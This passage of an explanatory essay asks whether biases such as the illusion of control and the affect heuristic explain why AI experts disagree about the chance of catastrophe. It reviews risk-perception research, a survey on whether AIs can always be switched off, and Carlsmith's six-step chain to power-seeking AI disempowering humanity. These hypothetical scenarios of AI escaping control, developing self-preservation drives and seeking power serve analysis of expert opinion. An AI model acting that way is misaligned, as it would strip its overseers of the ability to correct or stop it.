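That lottery result has been hard to reproduce. Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported failed attempts in 1995, and in 2016 Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto found no illusion of control in a die-rolling experiment with real money. The evidence from the broader literature looks stronger. The meta-analysis *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* gives a mean effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.75. With an effect of that size, the typical person who had a reason to feel in control would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. But the published average could be too high if failed experiments are less likely to be published.

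In 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore reported that people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. Feeling in control is therefore not proof of overconfidence, especially among people whose skill affects the outcome.

### Good and bad feelings

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging both risks and benefits by an overall good or bad feeling. People tend to see a technology they like as useful and safe, and one they dislike as useless and dangerous. Yet one might expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, because very risky technologies often survive only if they bring large benefits.

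Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this idea in 2000. In one experiment, students judged the risks and benefits of various technologies, some of them under time pressure. The hurried students showed a stronger tendency to pair high risk with low benefit. In another, students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Learning that a technology had large benefits tended to make it seem safer, and learning that it was risky tended to make it seem less useful, though there were exceptions.

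In this experiment, the researchers changed one judgment by giving information about the other, which the studies of dread had not done. A large replication by Emir Efendić and colleagues, published about two decades later, supported the main finding. The effect isn't purely emotional, though. A reader might reasonably infer that a technology with large benefits has attracted careful regulation and is therefore safer.

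The League of Women Voters study and its 2013 repeat both found little relationship between perceived risks and benefits, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the affect heuristic. In both studies, one group judged the risks and another judged the benefits, and the researchers compared the two groups' averages. That method can't detect a link between one person's judgments of risk and benefit. If half of the public loves nuclear power and the other half hates it, each person's two judgments may be closely connected even though the averages don't reveal it.

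### Strong emotions and small probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for what happens when a frightening or exciting outcome holds people's attention and they pay little regard to how likely it is. The best-known experiments are from a 2001 paper by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

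| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock became 99 times larger, but the price rose by less than half. Sunstein found a similar pattern when he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When he described the cancer neutrally, the median payment rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for one in 100,000. When he described it in gruesome detail, the median was $100 for both. However, the average payments rose with the risk in both versions, and the sample was small.

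Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments failed to replicate. Most of their students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite movie star if they were certain to get what they chose, but most preferred the kiss if they had only a 1% chance of getting it. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project repeated the experiment with about 7,000 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. Peter McGraw and colleagues have also suggested that the shock result has little to do with emotion, and that people may give similar prices at every probability because they find it hard to put a price on anything that isn't money.

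Even if probability neglect is real, these experiments don't show that fear changes a probability estimate, because the researchers told participants the probability and measured what they would pay or choose. An experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues after the September 11 attacks is closer to the question about AI. They prompted some Americans to feel afraid about terrorism and others to feel angry, then asked both groups to estimate various risks. The fear group gave higher estimates. Lerner explained that anger brings a sense of certainty and control, while fear does the reverse. Most individuals can do little about terrorism, so the effect was not limited to risks people can control, like smoking or careless driving.

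### What these effects predict about AI

Most of the research on control concerns personal risks, so it doesn't easily apply to a catastrophe that would kill everyone. A smoker can believe that cigarettes are deadly and still expect to escape cancer, but nobody can expect a better-than-average chance of escaping human extinction, because everyone faces the same risk.

Optimistic bias could still affect how people see their own organization. The head of an AI laboratory might think that its careful engineers will avoid mistakes that its rivals will make, and forget that the rivals have careful engineers too. But the predicted effect on p(doom) is small. Suppose that each of five laboratories independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the head of one laboratory puts its own risk at 0.5% but is right about the other four, the overall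 estimate falls only to 8.2%. Researchers could therefore detect this bias more easily by asking people about their own laboratory and its competitors separately.

If the illusion of control affects estimates of AI catastrophe, people who design, adjust and restart AI systems every day should give lower estimates than equally informed people who only watch. Their work gives them the choice and practice that made Langer's lottery feel like a game of skill. But they may also know more about how controllable the systems are, so a survey of the two groups couldn't show whether lower estimates came from a feeling of control or from knowledge. A researcher could instead randomly assign people to steer an AI system or to watch a recording of the same session, and then ask both groups how likely a future catastrophe is. If those who steered gave lower estimates, it would be hard to attribute the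 difference to knowledge, since both groups would have seen the same thing.

The affect heuristic could create opposed camps, because people who like AI would expect large benefits and little danger, and people who dislike it would expect the reverse. It can't explain why one person would expect AI to lead to either utopia or doom, because it pushes each person's estimates of risk and benefit in opposite directions. If people who gave high estimates of catastrophe also expected the greatest benefits from AI if it stayed under control, a shared belief that AI is powerful would be a better explanation.

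Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. That doesn't fit a strong affect heuristic. The survey is a poor test of a weak one, because each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so anyone who raised one figure had to lower another. Asking separately about the size of the benefits and the chance of catastrophe would avoid this problem.

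Probability neglect should affect what people want done about AI more than it affects their p(doom). Among frightened people, support for halting AI development should be nearly as strong at a p(doom) of 1% as at 50%, while among calm people it should rise with the estimate. The comparison with calm people is necessary because a 1% chance of extinction could justify drastic measures even to someone who takes probability into account. Harris and colleagues observed a tendency to overestimate the probability of severe outcomes. This tendency would raise estimates of extinction risk, but it would divide experts only if some found extinction more vivid or terrible than others did.

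None of these experiments measured p(doom), so we can only guess how large such effects might be. Suppose, generously, that losing a feeling of control shifted estimates by 0.62 standard deviations, the average effect in the meta-analysis. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the log-odds of their estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the shift would be about 1.4 in log-odds. That would move someone from 5% to about 18%, while gaining the same feeling would move them from 5% to just over 1%. Moving from 1% to 99% would take a shift more than six times as large.

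## Are experts in other fields subject to these effects?

Control and dread might affect AI experts less than the public, because experts know far more about the technology. Risk researchers long believed that experts in general judge a hazard by how many deaths they expect it to cause, while the public responds to dread.

An analyst calculates expected deaths by multiplying the deaths in each possible accident by its probability and adding up the results. Hansson quotes an example from the nuclear debate in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. A meltdown that kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year adds only 0.0005 expected deaths a year, or about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Someone who thinks this way will pay little attention to the worst case, which may be all that a frightened person thinks about.

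The evidence for this contrast came from one small group. In 1979, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared 15 professional risk assessors with members of the public. Across 30 hazards, the experts' average risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with estimated annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But the 15 included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and none of them could have specialized in everything from bicycles to nuclear power. They may simply have known the death statistics, in which case their ratings are weak evidence of how a specialist judges a hazard without such statistics.

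Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. Some studies did find a gap, but their expert and lay groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. For example, if most of the experts are men, and men tend to give lower risk ratings, the experts' average rating will be lower even if expertise has no effect.

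Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, tested accuracy directly by asking insurance underwriters and university students how likely various lethal events were. They report that both groups ranked the events quite well, and question whether experts are better at judging the size of a risk.

In a 2002 paper, Sjöberg called the simple picture of expert judgment "an urban legend in risk research". In his later review of the psychometric paradigm, he concluded that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge risks to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing them. This exception matters for AI because many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

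### What predicts experts' ratings?

One of the largest studies of experts, *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), examined the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw more risk than business consultants and people in federal organizations or private laboratories.

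*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same survey, of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. Respondents rated each stage of waste management from "no risk" to "extreme risk". For permanent storage, 25% chose one of the two highest ratings and 43% one of the two lowest. The most common answer was "slight risk", and the shares declined on either side of it, so the scientists' answers formed one broad peak even though the technology was bitterly contested.

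Beliefs about whether society can manage the waste were the best predictors of these ratings. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that, with the other predictors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief that the only solution is to stop producing waste was associated with a 0.29-standard-deviation increase in the risk rating. The corresponding increase was 0.23 for doubt that existing technology can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It was smaller, 0.15, for distrust of nuclear power companies' spokespeople. Political ideology had no detectable effect.

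This correlation may be weaker evidence that perceived controllability shapes experts' judgments than it first appears. A scientist who says that existing technology can make the risk acceptable has nearly answered the question of how big the risk is, so some of the correlation may exist only because people answer similar questions consistently.

The result for ideology is also less clear than it looks. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that worry about new technologies among some elite groups partly stands in for broader criticism of American society. The analysis of the scientists controlled for their views on whether the world was close to environmental disaster. If ideology affects risk ratings through such views, controlling for them would hide that effect.

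The scientists also reacted unevenly to new information, though less so than the public. About 81% said they would be likely to change their minds if a neutral source showed that the risks of nuclear waste were greater than they had thought, and 74% if it showed that the risks were smaller. Among the public, the figures were 70% and 53%. One scientist explained in the margin of the questionnaire that overestimating the risk would do less harm than underestimating it, which is a good reason for cautious policy but not for thinking an accident more probable.

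Toxicologists' views also differ by employer. In 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes the results, including an "affiliation bias" in which toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In 1993, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated much of the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. The table shows how many toxicologists in each country agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, one can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

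| Employer | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 42% |
| University | 49% | 58% |
| Government | 53% | 56% |

The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so a gap like the one between industry and universities would arise by chance about one time in ten. The American survey found the same pattern, which makes the gap more convincing. In Canada, about 70% of each group agreed with a more general statement that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict humans' reactions. Industry toxicologists were much more skeptical than the others only when the animal test had found cancer.

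The Canadian toxicologists' average risk ratings across 38 hazards correlated modestly with their values and trust. The correlation was 0.25 with the belief that people in authority tend to abuse their power, and 0.20 with egalitarian views. The correlation with feeling little control over their own health was 0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

In the Canadian survey, Slovic and colleagues gave every toxicologist the same table of results from experiments on rats and mice with a substance called "Chemical B", and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each of four groups of animals. Only eight people agreed with the official expert panel on all four. Those who thought nuclear power plants posed a high risk to society tended to see stronger evidence of cancer in the table, as did women. Nuclear power has no bearing on what a chemical does to rats, so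 a general outlook on risk may have influenced how these experts read the data. Any such influence was limited, because four predictors together explained only about 16% of the variation in their readings.

The evidence about trust is more mixed for nanotechnology. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 members of the public and 46 experts to rate 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards. When they averaged the answers for each item, dread and trust in government agencies helped to explain why both groups rated some items as riskier than others. Confidence in government agencies was also an important predictor of why some experts saw more risk than others.

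A larger survey did not confirm this. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, questioned 404 American and Canadian experts and found no significant effect of trust in agencies, but views did differ by role. Among those who develop nanomaterials, 61% thought the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, compared with 44% of the scientists who study health and safety and 28% of the regulators.

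Yet an expert's role explained only 4% of the variation in a combined rating of 14 uses of nanotechnology. The averages for developers and regulators were about half a standard deviation apart, while two equal bell curves begin to show two peaks only when their averages are about two standard deviations apart. How risky an expert found other technologies, such as pesticides and nuclear power, predicted the rating much better than role did.

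In *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology*, Savadori, Savio and colleagues (2004) found that experts considered every application less risky than the public did. In their study, only perceived harm and benefits predicted experts' judgments of food applications. For medical applications, the predictors were benefits, scientific knowledge, and the number and type of people exposed. Control and trust were not among the predictors in either case. The role of benefits is consistent with the affect heuristic, though it could also reflect sound reasoning.

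All four fields therefore offer some evidence that experts' views are related to their attitudes or employers. But the experts in these surveys judged how risky something is, or how strong the evidence is, and didn't estimate the probability of a disaster. A high risk rating doesn't imply a high probability, as the public's ratings of nuclear power showed.

### Knowledge, interest or self-selection?

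People who build a technology might rate it as safer because they understand its safeguards. They might also have a stake in believing it is safe, since their income, status and sense of doing good depend on the technology. Or they might have chosen to work on it because they already thought it was safe, while people who were worried went elsewhere.

A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose 200 students are choosing careers. Half put the chance of a serious accident at 2% and half at 10%. If 80 of the less worried students and 20 of the more worried ones join the industry, the average estimate will be 3.6% inside it and 8.4% outside, even though nobody has changed their mind. The same averages would appear if all 200 had started at 8.4% and those who joined had then moved to 3.6%, either because they learned about the safeguards or because they now had a financial interest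 in believing the industry was safe.

Adjusting for other differences between experts doesn't isolate the effect of their jobs. In the nanotechnology survey, the effect of an expert's role disappeared once Beaudrie and colleagues took account of gender, education, field and employer, and they concluded that attitudes explain the differences better than roles do. But a job can change attitudes. A regulator who spends years reading accident reports may come to favor precaution, and adjusting for that attitude would remove part of the job's effect. Slovic and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in Canada, where industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing and working with humans. Their skepticism about animal tests could come from that experience or from loyalty to their employers.

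Differences in knowledge explain only a little of the variation in scientists' risk ratings. The nuclear waste survey included three true-or-false statements about radiation, and scientists who got more of them right gave slightly lower risk ratings, with a standardized coefficient of just 0.09. However, a scientist can know whether the body can repair radiation damage without knowing whether a storage site will leak. Knowledge also doesn't always reassure people. Nanowerk's *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007) describes a case in which scientists were more concerned than the public about some of a technology's dangers.

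An experiment can isolate the effect of having a stake. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported that they had paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by the same set of offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, especially on the test that required more subjective judgment. Knowledge and self-selection can't explain this, because the researchers assigned the sides and everyone read the same files. The experiment shows that taking a side can shift an expert's judgment, but not how much of the gap in toxicology or nanotechnology comes from experts having a stake.

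To measure self-selection, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they chose a career, then ask again years later. If the people who joined the industry had given lower estimates from the start, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap. If the gap appeared only afterward, something about the work would have to be the cause, and that could be either knowledge or interest.

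### What carries over to AI?

AI experts probably resemble other experts in some respects. Their employers, their confidence in institutions and their general attitudes to technology may well be related to how dangerous they think AI is. The studies can't show how much these factors would change anyone's p(doom).

Evidence can also correct mistaken judgments more easily in these fields than in AI. Underwriters have death records, and nuclear engineers have accident reports and failure rates for pumps and valves. Toxicologists can give animals measured doses and count the tumors, though much of their disagreement is about what a result in rats means for people. AI has a growing record of smaller incidents but no catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to measure how much exposure to it is dangerous. Researchers must extrapolate from today's systems to far more capable ones, with no earlier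 cases to show how well such extrapolations work.

Outlook and loyalty may therefore have more influence on judgments about AI. Slovic's review *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values affect scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise, and the forensic experiment is consistent with this. However, a lack of direct evidence also leaves more room for reasonable disagreement, so even unbiased experts would give a wider range of estimates for AI catastrophe than for road deaths.

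Self-selection may work differently in AI, too. A toxicologist who feared chemicals would have had little reason to join a chemical company, but some people have joined AI companies because they think AI is dangerous and hope to make it safer. Amodei and LeCun, for example, have both built careers on developing AI, but only Amodei is seriously worried about it. If AI companies attract both unusually worried and unusually confident people, their views could cancel out in a survey average. The survey might then show no difference between people inside and outside the industry, even if their views had strongly influenced where they chose to work.

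## Do beliefs about controlling AI explain why AI experts differ?

AI experts disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control, and those who doubt it tend to worry more about catastrophe. The main evidence is the 2025 survey in which Field described two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The survey was small, and even a much larger one of the same kind couldn't show whether worried experts are reasoning soundly from a pessimistic premise or letting a feeling of helplessness raise their estimates.

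### A survey about switching AI off

During a research fellowship in Cambridge, Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers who took part came from Field's fellowship.

Field wrote the questions by having a language model pick out the main objections to AI safety arguments from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turning the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shortens the statements and gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in three groups.

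| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
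| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Answers varied most on the statement that we can always turn AIs off. Safety researchers almost unanimously rejected it, while academics averaged close to the middle of the scale. The two groups were much closer on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The typical academic seems to find it plausible that AI will behave like an agent, but is much less sure than safety researchers that people couldn't stop it.

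The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 (1.29 is 9/7, for instance), so there were probably only seven of them. If seven people gave the statement about the off switch nine points in total, none of them can have agreed with it. The gap between them and the academics is too wide to be due to chance, but seven people, most of them from one fellowship, can't represent the whole profession.

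### Two camps or one scale?

People with the tool outlook think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the agent outlook expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted to build AGI soon also agreed more that we can turn AIs off, giving that statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it.

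Field identified these outlooks by calculating the correlation between each pair of beliefs and linking them on a diagram if the correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The diagram includes only the statements with the strongest correlations. This method can show that certain beliefs go together, but a test for two camps would have to group people rather than beliefs.

Correlations of this size can easily appear within a single group. Suppose people's general worry about AI follows a single bell curve, and each answer reflects this worry plus influences specific to the question, whose variance is three times as large. The correlation between any two answers is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. That is enough to draw a line between every pair of beliefs, even though people are not divided into camps.

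The totals also suggest that many people fit neither outlook. Since 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The first statement belongs to the tool outlook and the second to the agent outlook, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and hears colleagues put it at 50% could sensibly agree with both.

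That example also shows why agreement with a statement is a poor substitute for a probability. Field's title mentions p(doom), but the paper describes no question asking respondents for theirs. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless cite the survey as finding one camp with a low p(doom) and another with a high one. That may well be true, but Field doesn't report the numbers that would show it.

### Does unfamiliarity make experts skeptical?

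Field suspects that many experts are skeptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. The survey asked how well respondents knew four concepts from that research. One was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. For scalable oversight, ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%.

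People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −0.4 to just below zero.

Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 20 members, about three of whom agreed. If it included all seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed, then about three of the other 13 (23%) did. The gap between 23% and 41% could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent effect of knowledge may just be the difference between safety researchers and everyone else.

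Concern can also lead to knowledge, because people who worry about AI look for things to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event began, attendees gave AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment an average chance of 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Differences in wording, answer format and date may explain part of the gap, but the attendees had also chosen to come, and may already have been more worried about AI.

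Communities can influence what people know and what they believe. Someone who joins a group of AI safety researchers learns its vocabulary while talking to people who are nearly all worried. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one person described those surveyed as heavily selected for shared beliefs, and another accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. They disagreed about how much memos by high-status members of the community had influenced attendees' priorities.

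Bareis and colleagues cite skeptics who have studied the debate about AI risk and consider the very idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs a milder objection, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. Someone could know every term in Field's survey and still find this argument convincing.

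Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were an excerpt about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others.

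If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, reading Russell might have reduced it. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study would do, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that size, comparing final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive but could still miss a small shift. Field takes the result as a sign that experts' outlooks resist change, which is possible, but a null result from 87 people can't establish it.

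### The middle term

A simple formula shows why even a strong link between beliefs about control and p(doom) wouldn't be evidence of bias:

p(doom) = P(capable systems) × P(control fails, given those) × P(catastrophe, given failure)

Suppose two experts both give an 80% chance that someone will build systems capable of causing a catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that losing control of such systems would lead to one. The first expert thinks there is a 2% chance that control would fail, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.8% chance of catastrophe for the first expert and 32% for the second. This fortyfold difference comes entirely from their beliefs about control.

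If experts calculate p(doom) partly from the chance that humans fail to control AI, a survey of many such experts would find a strong correlation between the two estimates. Any bias would be in how they estimated the chance of losing control, and the survey wouldn't detect it if experts gave the same answers for different reasons. One expert might put that chance at 0.8 after studying failed containment tests, and another might choose the same number because thinking about superintelligence makes them feel powerless. A third might have settled on a high p(doom) first and then chosen 0.8 to match.

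Under the formula, very high estimates also require more than pessimism about control. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so a p(doom) of 99.9% requires all three terms to be at least 99.9%, while a single term near zero is enough to bring the estimate near zero. This may partly explain why AI researchers' answers in 2023 clustered near zero, with a long tail of higher estimates.

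Expecting to lose control doesn't always mean expecting doom, either. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, extremely capable AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but p(doom) is only 15% because that AI would probably have good goals and keep them. Someone with this view thinks AI is probably uncontrollable but probably safe, which differs from both Yampolskiy's view and LeCun's.

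People may also mean different things by loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which individuals and groups can lose some control to AI far less capable than superintelligence, and says the potential for this has existed for a long time. Someone using the broad definition might put the chance of losing control at 80% and the chance that catastrophe follows at 5%. Someone using the narrow definition might say 4% and 100%. They would appear to disagree sharply about control, but in both cases the two probabilities multiply to 4%.

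### Where one group of reviewers disagreed

A longer chain, from the early 2020s, shows where some real estimates diverge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. His probabilities were:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically (65%).
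2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. The first two steps (52% combined) roughly correspond to the first term of the shorter formula, the next three (10% combined) to the failure of control, and the last (95%) to the third term.

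Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the terms in their similar formula, but these reviews come close to providing them. Nine of the 12 published reviews include a probability for every step. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability that control fails at about 1.5 in a million, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%. The table shows how much the other eight reviewers' estimates varied.

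| Term | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | 20% | 69% | 3.5 |
| Control fails | 2% | 64% | 28 |
| Catastrophe follows | 50% | 98% | 2 |

Control was by far the largest source of disagreement, even with Thorstad excluded. The reviewers agreed much more about what would follow if humanity lost power, partly because permanent disempowerment usually counts as an existential catastrophe by definition. The middle term also combines three steps, which gives it more room to vary. The reviewers were a handpicked mix of philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, so their answers don't show how much AI experts in general disagree about each term.

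In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, whose overall estimate was 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about technical controllability, giving step three, on the difficulty of alignment, 58% instead of 40%. But they gave step four 25% and step five 5%, compared with his 40% for step five, so they were much more optimistic that humanity would contain the damage. Field's question about the off switch could not have distinguished between these two beliefs.

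### Do chains understate the risk?

Several reviewers objected that splitting the argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes doom look too unlikely. People tend to give each step a moderate probability without fully imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. Yet a world that had released power-seeking AIs and failed to correct them would probably be bad at handling the next problem too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of these reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%.

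The number of steps also affects the final estimate. Someone who cautiously gives every step 80% will arrive at 51% with three steps and 26% with six. A reader of *Reviews of Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk* pointed out that even pointless steps lower the result. Adding ten conditions that are practically certain to hold, but giving each only 99%, reduces the estimate by about a tenth.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, reverses the approach. It starts with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, and examines how humanity might survive. This can make doom seem more likely. For example, someone who thinks of four ways to survive, and gives each a 20% chance of working if the others have failed, should put the chance of doom at 0.8⁴, or 41%. But forgetting a fifth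 way would make that figure too high, just as forgetting a route to disaster makes Carlsmith's too low.

A year after writing the report, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*. The objection about chains is a good reason to distrust the exact totals, but a weaker reason to doubt that the reviewers disagreed mainly about control, because they all worked through the same steps.

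### What experts say when they explain themselves

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) looks for the source of the disagreement in experts' own arguments, using language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The latest version covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026. It compares 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find the premises at the root of each conflict. Causal claims account for 40% of these roots, forecasts for 26%, claims about present facts for 19% and values for 11%.

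LeCun and Yampolskiy fundamentally disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, but Yampolskiy's point about second chances implies this pattern may not hold for an existential disaster.

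Other guests also raised issues besides control. Twelve speakers made the pessimists' main argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten made the optimists' main argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is a claim about the first term of the formula. Field's survey is consistent with this, since academics were much more likely than safety researchers to think AGI is too far away to worry about.

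Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the speakers hold their views. Someone who became a pessimist out of fear, or an optimist because their career depends on AI, could still give a careful causal argument afterward. Stated arguments can show which premises divide two people, but not what led each of them to accept their premises.

### How to separate bias from reasoning

No published study of AI experts appears to have varied their sense of control or measured their dread separately from their other beliefs. The Delphi study of 272 specialists can't connect beliefs about control with estimates of catastrophe because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't ask how tractable each risk is. Field's reading experiment came closer, because Aschenbrenner's text was more emotional than the others. But that text also made different arguments, so even a clear effect would have been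 hard to attribute to emotion.

A better experiment would give every expert the same technical file on an imaginary AI system, including its abilities, its record in containment tests and how reliably it shuts down. Half would first write about a time when they fixed a failing system, and half about a time when they could do nothing to fix one. Everyone would then estimate the three terms of the formula. Since both groups would have the same facts, if the second group rated control as more likely to fail, this would suggest that feeling powerless had raised their estimates.

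Such an experiment is feasible if the effect is large. Detecting a shift of 0.62 standard deviations, the average in the literature on the illusion of control, would take about 40 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 160. Researchers would also have to disguise the purpose of the writing task, because experts who guessed it might correct for the task's influence or give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

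Dread needs its own measure because the usual ratings of it include uncontrollability. Researchers could ask people how much the thought of an AI catastrophe frightens or upsets them, then ask for an overall p(doom) and, on another page, for the three terms. If frightened people's overall estimates exceeded the product of their own terms by more than calm people's did, dread would seem to be raising those estimates beyond what their stated premises justify. Even without such a difference, dread might have influenced the terms themselves.

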